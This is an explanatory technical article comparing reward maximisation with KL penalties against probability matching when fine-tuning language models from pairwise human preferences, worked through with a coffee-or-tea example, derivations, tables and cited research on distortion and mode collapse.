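# Matching preference probabilities or maximising reward when fine-tuning language models from pairwise feedback

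## How a language model is trained from pairwise choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's choices between its answers. People read two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a scoring model to thousands of these picks, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it is still a standard part of turning a raw language model into an assistant.

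People often disagree about which answer is better, so developers have to decide how the language model should handle that disagreement. The usual training objective moves the model towards high-scoring answers while keeping it close to its starting point. A rival objective trains it to give each answer as often as people would choose it. Both use the same choices and the same scoring model.

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. A *response* is the complete text the model generates for a prompt, and the same prompt can produce different responses because the draws are random. The *policy*, π, is the model viewed as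 a probability distribution over responses, where π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x.

The example used throughout comes from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024). Its prompt is "Please suggest a drink", and the two responses are "I would suggest coffee" and "I would suggest tea". If the model only ever gives these two responses, the probability that it suggests coffee fully describes its policy for this prompt.

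### Supervised fine-tuning

A model that has only been pretrained on web text continues whatever text it receives, and the continuation may or may not include an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, continues a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The output begins with George W. Bush, then moves on to a deadline for internet gambling rules, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

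Supervised fine-tuning corrects this. People write good responses to sample prompts, and developers train the model to predict those responses token by token, with the same loss function as in pretraining. The best-known account of the procedure is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT project. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses to some 13,000 prompts. One contractor might have answered the drink prompt by recommending coffee, and another by recommending tea.

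After this stage, the model answers in the right form, say with coffee 40% of the time and tea 60%. Developers keep a frozen copy, called the *reference model* (π_ref), and compare the policy to it during later training.

### From votes to rewards

The fine-tuned model then generates several responses to each prompt, and labelers compare them. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses at once, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Their labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair had split in the same proportion and labelers had voted independently, this rate would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16, so a fair amount of disagreement is normal even among people who have passed the same screening test.

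Suppose that 70 of 100 labelers choose coffee over tea. To turn such votes into scores, developers usually assume the *Bradley-Terry model*. Each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), its reward, and the probability that a labeler chooses y₁ over y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where exp(r) is e to the power r and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula is much older than language models. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his own interest in it to taste tests, where judges tire quickly and find it easier to compare a few samples at a time, and credits Ernst Zermelo with a first version in 1929, for chess players. In the older notation each item has a positive "worth", and the reward is the logarithm of the worth.

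Dividing the probability of one choice by the probability of the other gives the odds, exp(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). For the drinks, the odds are 70 to 30, or 7/3, so the reward difference is log(7/3), about 0.85 (using natural logarithms). A 51/49 split corresponds to a difference of 0.04, a 90/10 split to 2.20 and a 99/1 split to 4.60. No finite difference fits a unanimous vote exactly, because a larger difference always fits better.

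The *reward model* that produces these scores is itself a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by minimising the average, over all the recorded choices, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response that the labeler chose and y_l the one the labeler passed over. The loss is small when the chosen response has much the higher reward and large when the order is wrong.

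Coffee wins most of the votes, but the 30 votes for tea keep this loss from driving coffee's reward up without limit. If d is the reward of coffee minus the reward of tea, the average loss over the hundred votes is −0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d). At d = 0, where the reward model treats the drinks as equal, the loss is 0.69. At d = 3, where the predicted split is about 95 to 5, it rises to 0.95 because each vote for tea now adds a lot to the loss. The minimum, 0.61, is where σ(d) = 0.7, which is again d = log(7/3). Xiao and colleagues prove more generally that if choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data reflect their true distribution, the reward model with the lowest loss reproduces the true choice probabilities, so it captures the size of a majority as well as which option the majority prefers.

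Real reward models fall short of this ideal. They tend to overfit, so developers usually train them for a single pass over the data, as Lambert notes. When a pair has received only one vote, the reward model can reflect divided preferences only by learning from similar pairs where the vote went the other way.

Fitting one set of rewards to everybody's votes also averages over voters with different preferences. Bradley recounts a 1952 example in which two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets, each comparing every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the second judge chose it in 7 of 10. On a scale where the three diets' worths add up to 1, separate fits give that diet a worth of 0.05 for the first judge and 0.53 for the second. A fit to the pooled votes gives 0.25, which matches neither judge. The 70/30 vote on drinks could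 likewise come from two groups with strong preferences or from a hundred people with weak ones, and the reward difference would be 0.85 in both cases.

### What the votes leave undetermined

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 0.85 for coffee and 0 for tea predict a 70/30 split, and so do rewards of 10.85 and 10. Because the votes determine only this difference, a reward of 5 has no meaning on its own, and rewards for different prompts can't be compared without a further convention. Ouyang and colleagues' convention was to shift all rewards so that the responses written by their contractors averaged 0. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the choice of convention is harmless, because adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy under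 the usual objective.

The scale of the rewards, by contrast, cannot be chosen arbitrarily, because rewards are measured in log odds. Doubling every reward would turn the difference of 0.85 into 1.69 and change the predicted split from 70/30 to roughly 84/16. Any objective that multiplies or divides the rewards therefore changes the split they represent.

### More than two responses

Most prompts have far more than two possible responses. The usual extension, the *Plackett-Luce model*, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which a person picks a favourite from the whole set, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. At each stage, the probability of picking a response is proportional to exp(r). *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) gives the formula for three items and also covers the general case.

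Suppose the drink prompt has a third response, "I would suggest water", with a reward of −0.41, compared with 0 for tea and 0.85 for coffee. The values of exp(r) for coffee, tea and water are about 2.33, 1 and 0.67, a ratio of 7 : 3 : 2. A person choosing one of the three drinks picks coffee with probability 7/12, or 58%, tea with probability 25% and water with probability 17%. The ranking coffee, tea, water has probability 7/12 × 3/5, or 35%. The odds of choosing coffee over tea are still 7 to 3, because in this model the odds between two responses do not depend on the other options.

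Extended to every possible response, the same rule gives what this subject's literature needs most, the *choice probabilities*:

p(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′)),

where the sum runs over all responses y′ to the prompt. Any constant added to the rewards cancels out of this fraction too. No labeler ever faces a choice among all possible texts, of course. The choice probabilities are an extrapolation from pairs, and they depend on the assumption that the pairwise formula holds throughout.

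### Reinforcement learning, entropy and KL divergence

In the last stage, the language model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and about 31,000 prompts. This stage needs no further human votes because the reward model replaces the labelers. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

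Developers rarely maximise reward alone. A reward model is reliable only for responses like those in its training data, and a policy that strays far from them can reach high scores with poor text. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, and also to preserve variety by stopping the policy from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. How far it preserves variety is disputed, and following the argument requires two definitions.

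*Entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. It is the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses. For a policy that gives coffee 70% of the time and tea 30%, it is

−0.7 × log 0.7 − 0.3 × log 0.3 = 0.61.

An even split has an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible with two responses. A policy that gives coffee 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.06, and one that always gives coffee has an entropy of 0.

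The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution is from another. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), again over the policy's own responses, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are the same. With the reference model at 40% coffee and 60% tea, the 70/30 policy has a divergence of

0.7 × log(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.6) = 0.18,

while a policy that always gives coffee has a divergence of log(1/0.4), or 0.92. If the reference model gave tea no probability at all, any policy that ever suggested tea would have an infinite divergence.

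The KL divergence equals the *cross-entropy* with the reference model minus the policy's own entropy. The cross-entropy is the average of −log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's responses, and it is high when the policy favours responses that the reference model finds unlikely. For the 70/30 policy, the cross-entropy is 0.79 and the entropy is 0.61, which gives the divergence of 0.18. A KL penalty therefore penalises responses that are improbable under the reference model and rewards spreading probability across responses.

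Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no separate reward model because the best policy under the standard objective determines the reward differences. For that policy, the reward of coffee minus that of tea equals β times the difference between their values of log(π/π_ref). Developers substitute this expression for the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry loss and fit the policy directly to the recorded choices.

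Lambert places this training second among the three kinds that now follow pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning comes before it, and developers use reinforcement learning alongside it on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. A drink suggestion can't be checked this way, so the votes are the only evidence of what a good suggestion is, and voters disagree.

Rafailov and colleagues open their paper with a case where matching the split in people's views would be plainly wrong. They observe that a model may need to represent a misconception held by half of all people, but nobody wants it to assert that misconception in half of its responses. Xiao and colleagues begin with a 51/49 vote between two responses. Maximising reward with no penalty leads the model to give the first response every time, so the 49% never get the one they prefer. The drink suggestion differs from both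 cases, because it involves no misconception and 70/30 is a clearer majority than 51/49. If the reward model has captured the 70/30 split, should the language model answer "coffee" always, or 70% of the time?

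## What each objective makes the model do

"Always coffee" and "coffee 70% of the time" are both best policies under one general objective, with different weights on its terms. The standard objective gives the two parts of the KL penalty, cross-entropy and entropy, the same weight. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each part its own weight:

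average reward + α × (entropy of π) − β × (cross-entropy of π with π_ref).

The *entropy weight* α sets how strongly the objective favours spreading probability over many responses. The *reference weight* β sets how strongly it penalises responses with low probability under the reference model. When α = β, the last two terms add up to −β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), the usual penalty.

### Deriving the best policy

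Take a single prompt. Let π_i be the policy's probability for response i, r_i the reward of that response and q_i its probability under the reference model. The objective is then

J = Σ π_i r_i − α Σ π_i log π_i + β Σ π_i log q_i,

and the task is to choose the π_i, which must add up to 1, so that J is as large as possible.

Suppose α is above 0, and consider moving a tiny amount of probability from tea to coffee. The effect on J is the amount moved times the difference between the two responses' marginal values, where the marginal value of response i is the derivative of J with respect to π_i:

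r_i − α log π_i − α + β log q_i.

If coffee had the higher marginal value, moving probability to it would raise J, so the policy could not yet be the best one. At the best policy, all the marginal values must therefore equal the same number, λ (the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities add up to 1). Solving for log π_i gives

log π_i = r_i/α + (β/α) log q_i − (1 + λ/α).

The last bracket is the same for every response. Taking exponentials turns it into a common factor, which the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 then fixes. The result is

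π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) × exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses.

Substituting this formula back into the objective confirms that it gives a maximum. If π* is the policy just derived, then for any other policy π

J(π) = α log Z − α × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is 0 only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives this argument for the KL penalty. Maximising the objective amounts to fitting the policy to a target distribution that the rewards, the reference model and the weights determine before training begins. A narrow target produces a narrow policy even if the optimisation works perfectly. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about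 low KL weights.

The formula describes the target of training, which the policy may not reach. It assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the maximum, and Xiao and colleagues adopt both as working hypotheses. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, observe that even in training runs with no explicit KL penalty, the policy tends to stay near its starting point because developers rarely train to convergence. Stopping early can weaken the effects described below, but Xiao and colleagues point out that it doesn't change the target.

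With only two responses, Z cancels out of the odds, and the formula becomes a weighted sum:

log odds of the policy = (1/α) × log odds of the votes + (β/α) × log odds of the reference model.

The reward difference equals the log odds of the votes, which for the drinks are 0.85 in favour of coffee. The reference model suggests coffee 40% of the time, so its log odds are −0.41. With both weights at 1, these add up to 0.44, so the best policy suggests coffee 61% of the time.

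### Special cases

*Pure reward maximisation* sets both weights to 0. The formula would then divide by zero, but the average reward is highest when all the probability is on the answer with the largest reward. The policy therefore gives coffee every time, whether the vote was 51/49 or 99/1. If two of the hundred voters switched, turning 51/49 into 49/51, the best policy would jump from always coffee to always tea. At an exact tie, every mixture of the two is equally good. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) recommends adding an entropy term to remedy this instability, because the term breaks ties and gives a single best policy that changes smoothly with the rewards.

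The *KL penalty* sets α = β and gives π ∝ π_ref × exp(r/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* explains that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. The votes count once at β = 1 and ten times at β = 0.1, as if we had multiplied together the odds from ten separate panels that each split 70/30. The reference model's odds count once in either case, so lowering β gives the votes more weight relative to the reference model but never removes its influence.

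When two responses have equal rewards, their reward terms cancel, so they keep the ratio they had under the reference model at any β above 0. Nicolicioiu and colleagues illustrate this with a policy choosing among 100 actions, divided into four blocks, two of which earn the same reward. They trained the policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. With any positive KL weight, the policy continued to use both rewarded blocks. However, rewards fitted to human votes are rarely exactly equal, and a small β magnifies small differences.

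*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches 0, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference model supports. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this narrowing to the average-reward term itself. On this account, the KL penalty counteracts the narrowing but does not remove its cause, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully to prevent collapse.

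*Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* sets β = 0 and keeps α. This removes the reference model and leaves π ∝ exp(r/α), the form that Çağatan and Akgün (2025) derive in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. Researchers in this branch of reinforcement learning call α the temperature and usually tune it to encourage exploration or improve performance. With the 70/30 vote, the model picks coffee 84% of the time at α = 0.5 and 60% at α = 2, so removing the reference model is not enough to reproduce the vote.

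*Matching* sets β = 0 and α = 1. The formula then reduces to exp(r) divided by its sum over all responses, which is the definition of the choice probabilities. When the options are coffee and tea, the policy suggests coffee 70% of the time. When water is added, it suggests coffee, tea and water in the ratio 7 : 3 : 2. Halving α to 0.5 would square those numbers, giving a ratio of 49 : 9 : 4 and raising coffee's share from 58% to 79%. Xiao and colleagues, who propose the matching objective, prove that an entropy term with weight 1 is essentially the only regulariser that always makes the policy match the choice probabilities.

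A KL penalty with β = 1 would also match the votes if the reference model gave every response the same probability, because the cross-entropy would then be the same for every policy. No trained language model does this, and one that gave all strings of tokens equal probability would produce almost nothing but gibberish.

### Worked numbers

The table shows the percentage of the time that the best policy gives the response the majority prefers. The neutral reference model gives the two responses equal probability. The other reference model gives the majority's preferred response only 10% of the time.

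| Weights | Neutral, 51/49 vote | Neutral, 70/30 vote | Neutral, 80/20 vote | 10/90 reference, 51/49 vote | 10/90 reference, 70/30 vote | 10/90 reference, 80/20 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = β = 0 (reward only) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| α = β = 0.01 (KL penalty) | 98 | over 99.9999 | over 99.9999 | 86 | over 99.9999 | over 99.9999 |
| α = β = 0.1 (KL penalty) | 60 | 99.98 | 99.9999 | 14 | 99.8 | 99.999 |
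| α = β = 1 (KL penalty) | 51 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 21 | 31 |
| α = 0.1, β = 0 (maximum entropy) | 60 | 99.98 | 99.9999 | 60 | 99.98 | 99.9999 |
| α = 1, β = 0.1 (separate weights) | 51 | 70 | 80 | 46 | 65 | 76 |
| α = 1, β = 0 (matching) | 51 | 70 | 80 | 51 | 70 | 80 |

A small KL weight exaggerates the majority preference. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds of the vote to between the 10th and the 100th power. At 0.1, an 80/20 vote with a neutral reference model becomes odds of about a million to one. Xiao and colleagues state that, at this weight, the policy's share for the preferred response exceeds 99% when preference for it is above 70%. Under the formula, the threshold is lower, at about 61%.

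Even so, the policy never completely eliminates the minority's response. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every option some probability, the best policy under a KL penalty does too, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This guarantee is weak, because a response that appears once in a million draws has a positive probability but users are unlikely to see it.

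A large KL weight instead passes the reference model's leaning on to the policy. At β = 1, the policy multiplies the odds from the votes by the reference model's odds, so a response that 70% of people prefer, but that the reference model chooses only 10% of the time, appears 21% of the time. Raising β further moves the policy closer to the reference model's 10%.

The two distortions can occur at the same weight on different prompts. With β = 0.1 and the 10/90 reference model, the policy gives the majority's choice almost every time after an 80/20 vote, but only 14% of the time after a 51/49 vote. The preferred response becomes the more likely one only when the reward difference exceeds β times the log of the reference odds against it. Here that threshold is 0.1 × log 9, or 0.22, which corresponds to a vote of about 55.5 to 44.5. The policy stays close to the reference model when the majority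 is well below that level, and favours the majority's choice much more strongly than the vote did when it is well above.

For a single prompt, a developer could sometimes find a β at which the two distortions cancel. With the drink prompt's original 40/60 reference model, β = 0.68 gives coffee exactly 70% of the time. With the 10/90 reference model, β would need to be 0.28. If the reference model already suggested coffee 90% of the time, no positive β would lower that to 70%, because the votes also favour coffee and can only raise its share. Training uses the same β for every prompt, so the distortions would cancel on a given prompt only by chance.

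Real reference models may also lean more strongly towards one response than the table assumes. Xiao and colleagues sampled random pairs of responses from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and calculated how each reference model divided its probability within each pair. The shares were often close to 0 or 1, whereas the reward model's choice probabilities for the same pairs were spread much more evenly. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, since every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1. If the reference odds are 99 to 1 against a response that 70% of people prefer, a model trained with a KL penalty gives that response 2% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

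Separate weights allow a compromise. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the votes still count once, but the reference model's log odds count for only a tenth as much, so the 70/30 vote with a 10/90 reference model gives 65%. Slocum and colleagues describe the ratio α/β as a temperature applied to whole responses. Raising the entropy weight from β to α has the same effect as taking the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β, raising each response's probability to the power β/α, and rescaling. In this example, the KL penalty at 0.1 gives odds of about 532 to 1, and taking the tenth root gives odds of 1.87 to 1, or 65%. This leaves the responses in the same order of probability.

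### Why the scale of the rewards matters

An entropy weight of 1 is special only because the Bradley-Terry fit expresses rewards in log odds. Suppose a developer multiplies every reward by k. The objective becomes

k × (average reward) + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy,

which equals k times

average reward + (α/k) × entropy − (β/k) × cross-entropy.

Multiplying a whole objective by a positive number does not change which policy is best. Multiplying the rewards by k therefore has the same effect as dividing both weights, α and β, by k. If the rewards double while α stays at 1 and β at 0, the policy gives coffee 84% of the time instead of 70%. Raising α to 2 restores the original split.

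Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still lead to different policies under a KL penalty. If one reward model scores coffee 0.85 above tea and the other scores it 8.5 above, both rank coffee higher, and a test that only counts correct rankings would score them equally. With a neutral reference model and β = 1, the first leads to a policy that answers coffee 70% of the time, and the second to one that does so 99.98% of the time.

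A reported β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. Direct preference optimisation avoids this ambiguity because it fits the policy directly to the votes, so its implied rewards are in log odds and the table's KL rows apply unchanged. In reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, those rows apply only if nobody has rescaled the rewards after fitting.

Rescaling rewards is common because a standard scale makes training more stable. One method, whitening, subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. The subtraction is harmless because only reward differences matter, but dividing by a standard deviation of s multiplies the effective β by s. A nominal β of 0.1 acts like 0.3 if the fitted rewards have a standard deviation of 3, and like 0.05 if the standard deviation is 0.5.

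GRPO goes further and normalises rewards separately for each prompt. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that dividing by the standard deviation changes the effective temperature, which can then vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose the model generates eight responses to the drink prompt, four suggesting coffee and four suggesting tea. The average reward is halfway between the two rewards and the standard deviation is half their difference, so after normalisation coffee scores +1 and tea scores −1. A 51/49 vote and a 99/1 vote would therefore give the same normalised rewards, and setting α = 1 could not recover the size of the majority.

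Even without normalisation, the fitted scale is right only if the reward model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted splits match how people vote. If a reward model predicts 84/16 where people split 70/30, its reward difference is twice what it should be, and a policy that matches it will reproduce the error. Xiao and colleagues suggest that β can help by acting as a calibration parameter. In their experiments, the reward to match is the fitted reward divided by β, with β set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Dividing by 0.1 multiplies every reward difference by ten, so a fitted split of 70/30 becomes a target of 99.98/0.02. That would correct a reward model that greatly understated how much people agree. An overfitted reward model usually overstates it, and correcting that would take a β above 1.

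## The case for maximising reward

A user who asks for a drink suggestion gets one response. Suppose 60% of users prefer response A, 40% prefer response B, and the model cannot tell who is asking. If it always gives A, it pleases 60% of users. A matching policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time to everyone alike, so the share of users who get the response they prefer is

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

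If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, always giving A pleases the most people. A policy that gives A with probability q pleases a share of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1.

If a share p of users, more than half, prefers one of two responses, matching lowers the share of pleased users by (1 − p)(2p − 1) compared with always giving the popular response. The loss peaks at 12.5 percentage points, for a 75/25 split. It is only about one point at 51/49, where either response pleases about half of users, and at 99/1, where matching gives the popular response almost every time. If people's favourite drinks are coffee, tea and water in the ratio 7:3:2, always suggesting coffee gives 58% of people their favourite, while matching gives 43% theirs.

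A small KL penalty keeps most of this advantage. With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, if 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, the policy gives A 98% of the time, which pleases 59.7% of users.

### Probability matching in people

Psychologists have studied the same choice for decades as *probability matching*. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) paid people to guess which of two shapes would earn a reward. One shape earned a reward on 70% of trials, so always choosing it would be right 70% of the time, while matching would be right only 58% of the time. After 480 trials, 13 of 39 participants were choosing the better shape almost every time, and 11 were matching. When a third shape made the task harder, 26 of 39 settled on the best shape. Guinea baboons rewarded with wheat pellets all settled on the best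 shape, whether there were two shapes or three.

In *Probability matching does not decrease under cognitive load* (2019), Schulze, James and colleagues told 162 students that a sequence was completely random and paid them a cent for each correct prediction. One outcome came up 75% of the time, yet only about a third of the students predicted it in at least 95% of the last hundred trials. Some researchers think people match because they are looking for patterns, while others think matching is a mental shortcut. Whatever the cause, people who match on a random sequence can expect fewer correct guesses than if they always predicted the more common outcome.

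A language model answering an unknown user is in much the same position as these participants, except that a participant collects all the winnings, whereas the model's successes and failures affect different people. Saldana and colleagues describe an evolutionary argument in which this difference matters. If every member of a population makes the choice that works 70% of the time, the whole population dies out the first time that choice fails, but a population that mixes its choices survives. The argument applies when a shared failure is catastrophic, so it doesn't apply to a disappointing drink suggestion.

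### Votes as noisy judgements

The case for maximising reward is stronger when votes are fallible judgements about which response is better for everyone, rather than expressions of different tastes. Suppose one of two responses is correct and each voter independently picks it 60% of the time. The majority of 11 voters is right 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 voters about 98% of the time, as Condorcet's jury theorem predicts. A policy that chooses responses in proportion to the votes is right only 60% of the time, however many people vote.

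We can use the same reasoning to estimate how much to sharpen a vote. Suppose each voter has a 70% chance of picking the better drink, and a hundred voters split 70/30 for coffee. Each vote for coffee multiplies the odds that coffee is better by 7/3, and each vote for tea divides them by 7/3. After the opposing votes cancel, 40 votes for coffee remain, so the odds rise by a factor of (7/3)⁴⁰. A KL penalty raises the odds of the vote to the power 1/β, so β = 0.025 gives the same exponent, and this value is within the usual range of 0.01 to 0.1.

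The calculation assumes that labelers' errors are independent. If labelers share a bias toward long or confident answers, 40 surplus votes carry much less information than the formula implies, and a small β makes the model almost certain to repeat the shared mistake. The calculation also assumes that a better answer exists, which depends on how much of the disagreement in real data is error.

Many developers already treat disagreement as error. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that many prominent systems replace split votes with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. This discards the size of the majority, so a policy that matched the resulting rewards perfectly would still not reproduce the original split. The survey also reports that methods with a single reward have worked well on tasks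 where evaluators largely agree.

### The reference model as a prior

Labellers judge a limited number of responses, and they don't know everything the language model learned from its training text. Suppose a user asks when two countries signed a treaty. The reference model gives the right year 90% of the time and a wrong year 10% of the time. Labellers who can't tell which is right split 50/50, so the two responses get equal rewards. A matching policy gives the wrong year half the time. A policy that maximises reward under a KL penalty of any strength keeps the reference model's 90/10 split.

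In the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, the reference model is the prior, and a tied vote gives no reason to change it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the reward as specifying a log-likelihood, the logarithm of how probable the evidence would be if a given response were right. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that the same reading holds for an agent's whole sequence of states.

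In Bayesian terms, matching starts from a prior under which all strings of tokens are equally plausible, so the reward model alone has to rule out every ungrammatical or false text, including kinds of text absent from its training data.

The Bayesian reading is a better argument for the KL penalty than for reward maximisation itself. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argues that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one response were the best, we would not want a model that generates only that response. Researchers have seen pure reward maximisation reduce fluency and variety in translation, summarisation and dialogue. Other methods that fit a language model to a target distribution without maximising reward perform comparably to the KL-penalised objective. The paper concludes that the KL-penalised objective works because it fits the model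 to a good target distribution.

It also concedes that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing β. The choice is difficult because a small β is needed to average out labelers' errors and a large one to protect the reference model's knowledge. Suppose the labelers in the treaty example lean slightly towards the wrong year, by 55 to 45. The policy still gives the right year 88% of the time at β = 1, but only 55% of the time at β = 0.1 and almost never at β = 0.01.

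The KL penalty may also matter less in practice than in theory. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance from the reference model. At the same distance, the penalty raises the reward model's score but doesn't improve the quality that the score is meant to measure.

### Average utility and distortion

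Counting pleased users gives each the same weight, although some may care much more about the answer than others. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a method can lose because votes don't show how much users care. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses x over y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), which gives a separate Bradley-Terry model for each user.

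The Bradley-Terry temperature η sets how reliably choices follow utilities. Halpern and colleagues also use η, while Gölz and colleagues write it as β. Their β is unrelated to the reference weight. At η = 4.6, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time.

A method's *distortion* is the best average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. It is measured for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of that. The bounds below assume a single prompt and unlimited comparisons.

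Some loss is unavoidable. For example, suppose that η = 5 and that 20% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The first group votes for A almost every time, but the second votes against it only 62% of the time, so A ties with every other response at 50/50. The other responses also tie with one another. Yet A has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. Since the votes don't distinguish A, a method that relies on them can achieve an expected utility of only about 0.08 when there are many responses, which is a distortion of 2.5.

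Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. This limit applies to matching policies as well as to reward maximisers.

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) searches, without a reward model, for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other permitted policy. Like reward maximisation, it doesn't match vote shares. If the vote between two responses is 60/40 and there is no reference constraint, NLHF always gives the more popular one.

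RLHF has weaker guarantees, and DPO shares them because the two are equivalent in this analysis. Without a reference constraint, RLHF's distortion is at least about η for large η, and at most the square of the unavoidable limit. At η = 4.6, the limit is 2.3, so RLHF's distortion is at most 5.5. When the policy must stay close to a reference model, the distortion can grow exponentially with η.

The proof uses three responses, and a version with drinks and η = 10 shows how the loss arises. Nearly everyone values coffee at 1, tea at 0.1 and water at 0, but two people in 10,000 value water at 1 and the other drinks at 0. Coffee appears in the comparison data about 22,000 times as often as tea or water, so tea and water are almost always compared with coffee. Water wins 2.5 in 10,000 of these comparisons and tea only 2.2, because water's few supporters almost always vote for it. The reward model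 therefore scores water above tea.

Now suppose the reference model hardly ever suggests coffee and divides its suggestions equally between tea and water. The KL constraint lets the policy shift almost freely between tea and water, but prevents it from making coffee common. Maximising reward then produces a policy that suggests water almost every time, for an average utility of about 0.0002. Suggesting tea would have achieved 0.1, 500 times as much. Without the KL constraint, the policy would have suggested coffee.

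Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the reference model tends to give. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, which caps extreme values. In a representative range of KL strengths, distortion grows in proportion to η × B, up to logarithmic factors. B is an upper bound on the log of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. In the drinks example, B is at least 9.3. When the two distributions are the same, distortion grows only in proportion to η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The reply concludes that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

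Developers can partly control this mismatch by choosing which responses labelers compare. In the InstructGPT project, labelers compared responses from the fine-tuned model itself, which keeps the two distributions close. They may not be close if a developer reuses comparisons of other models' responses.

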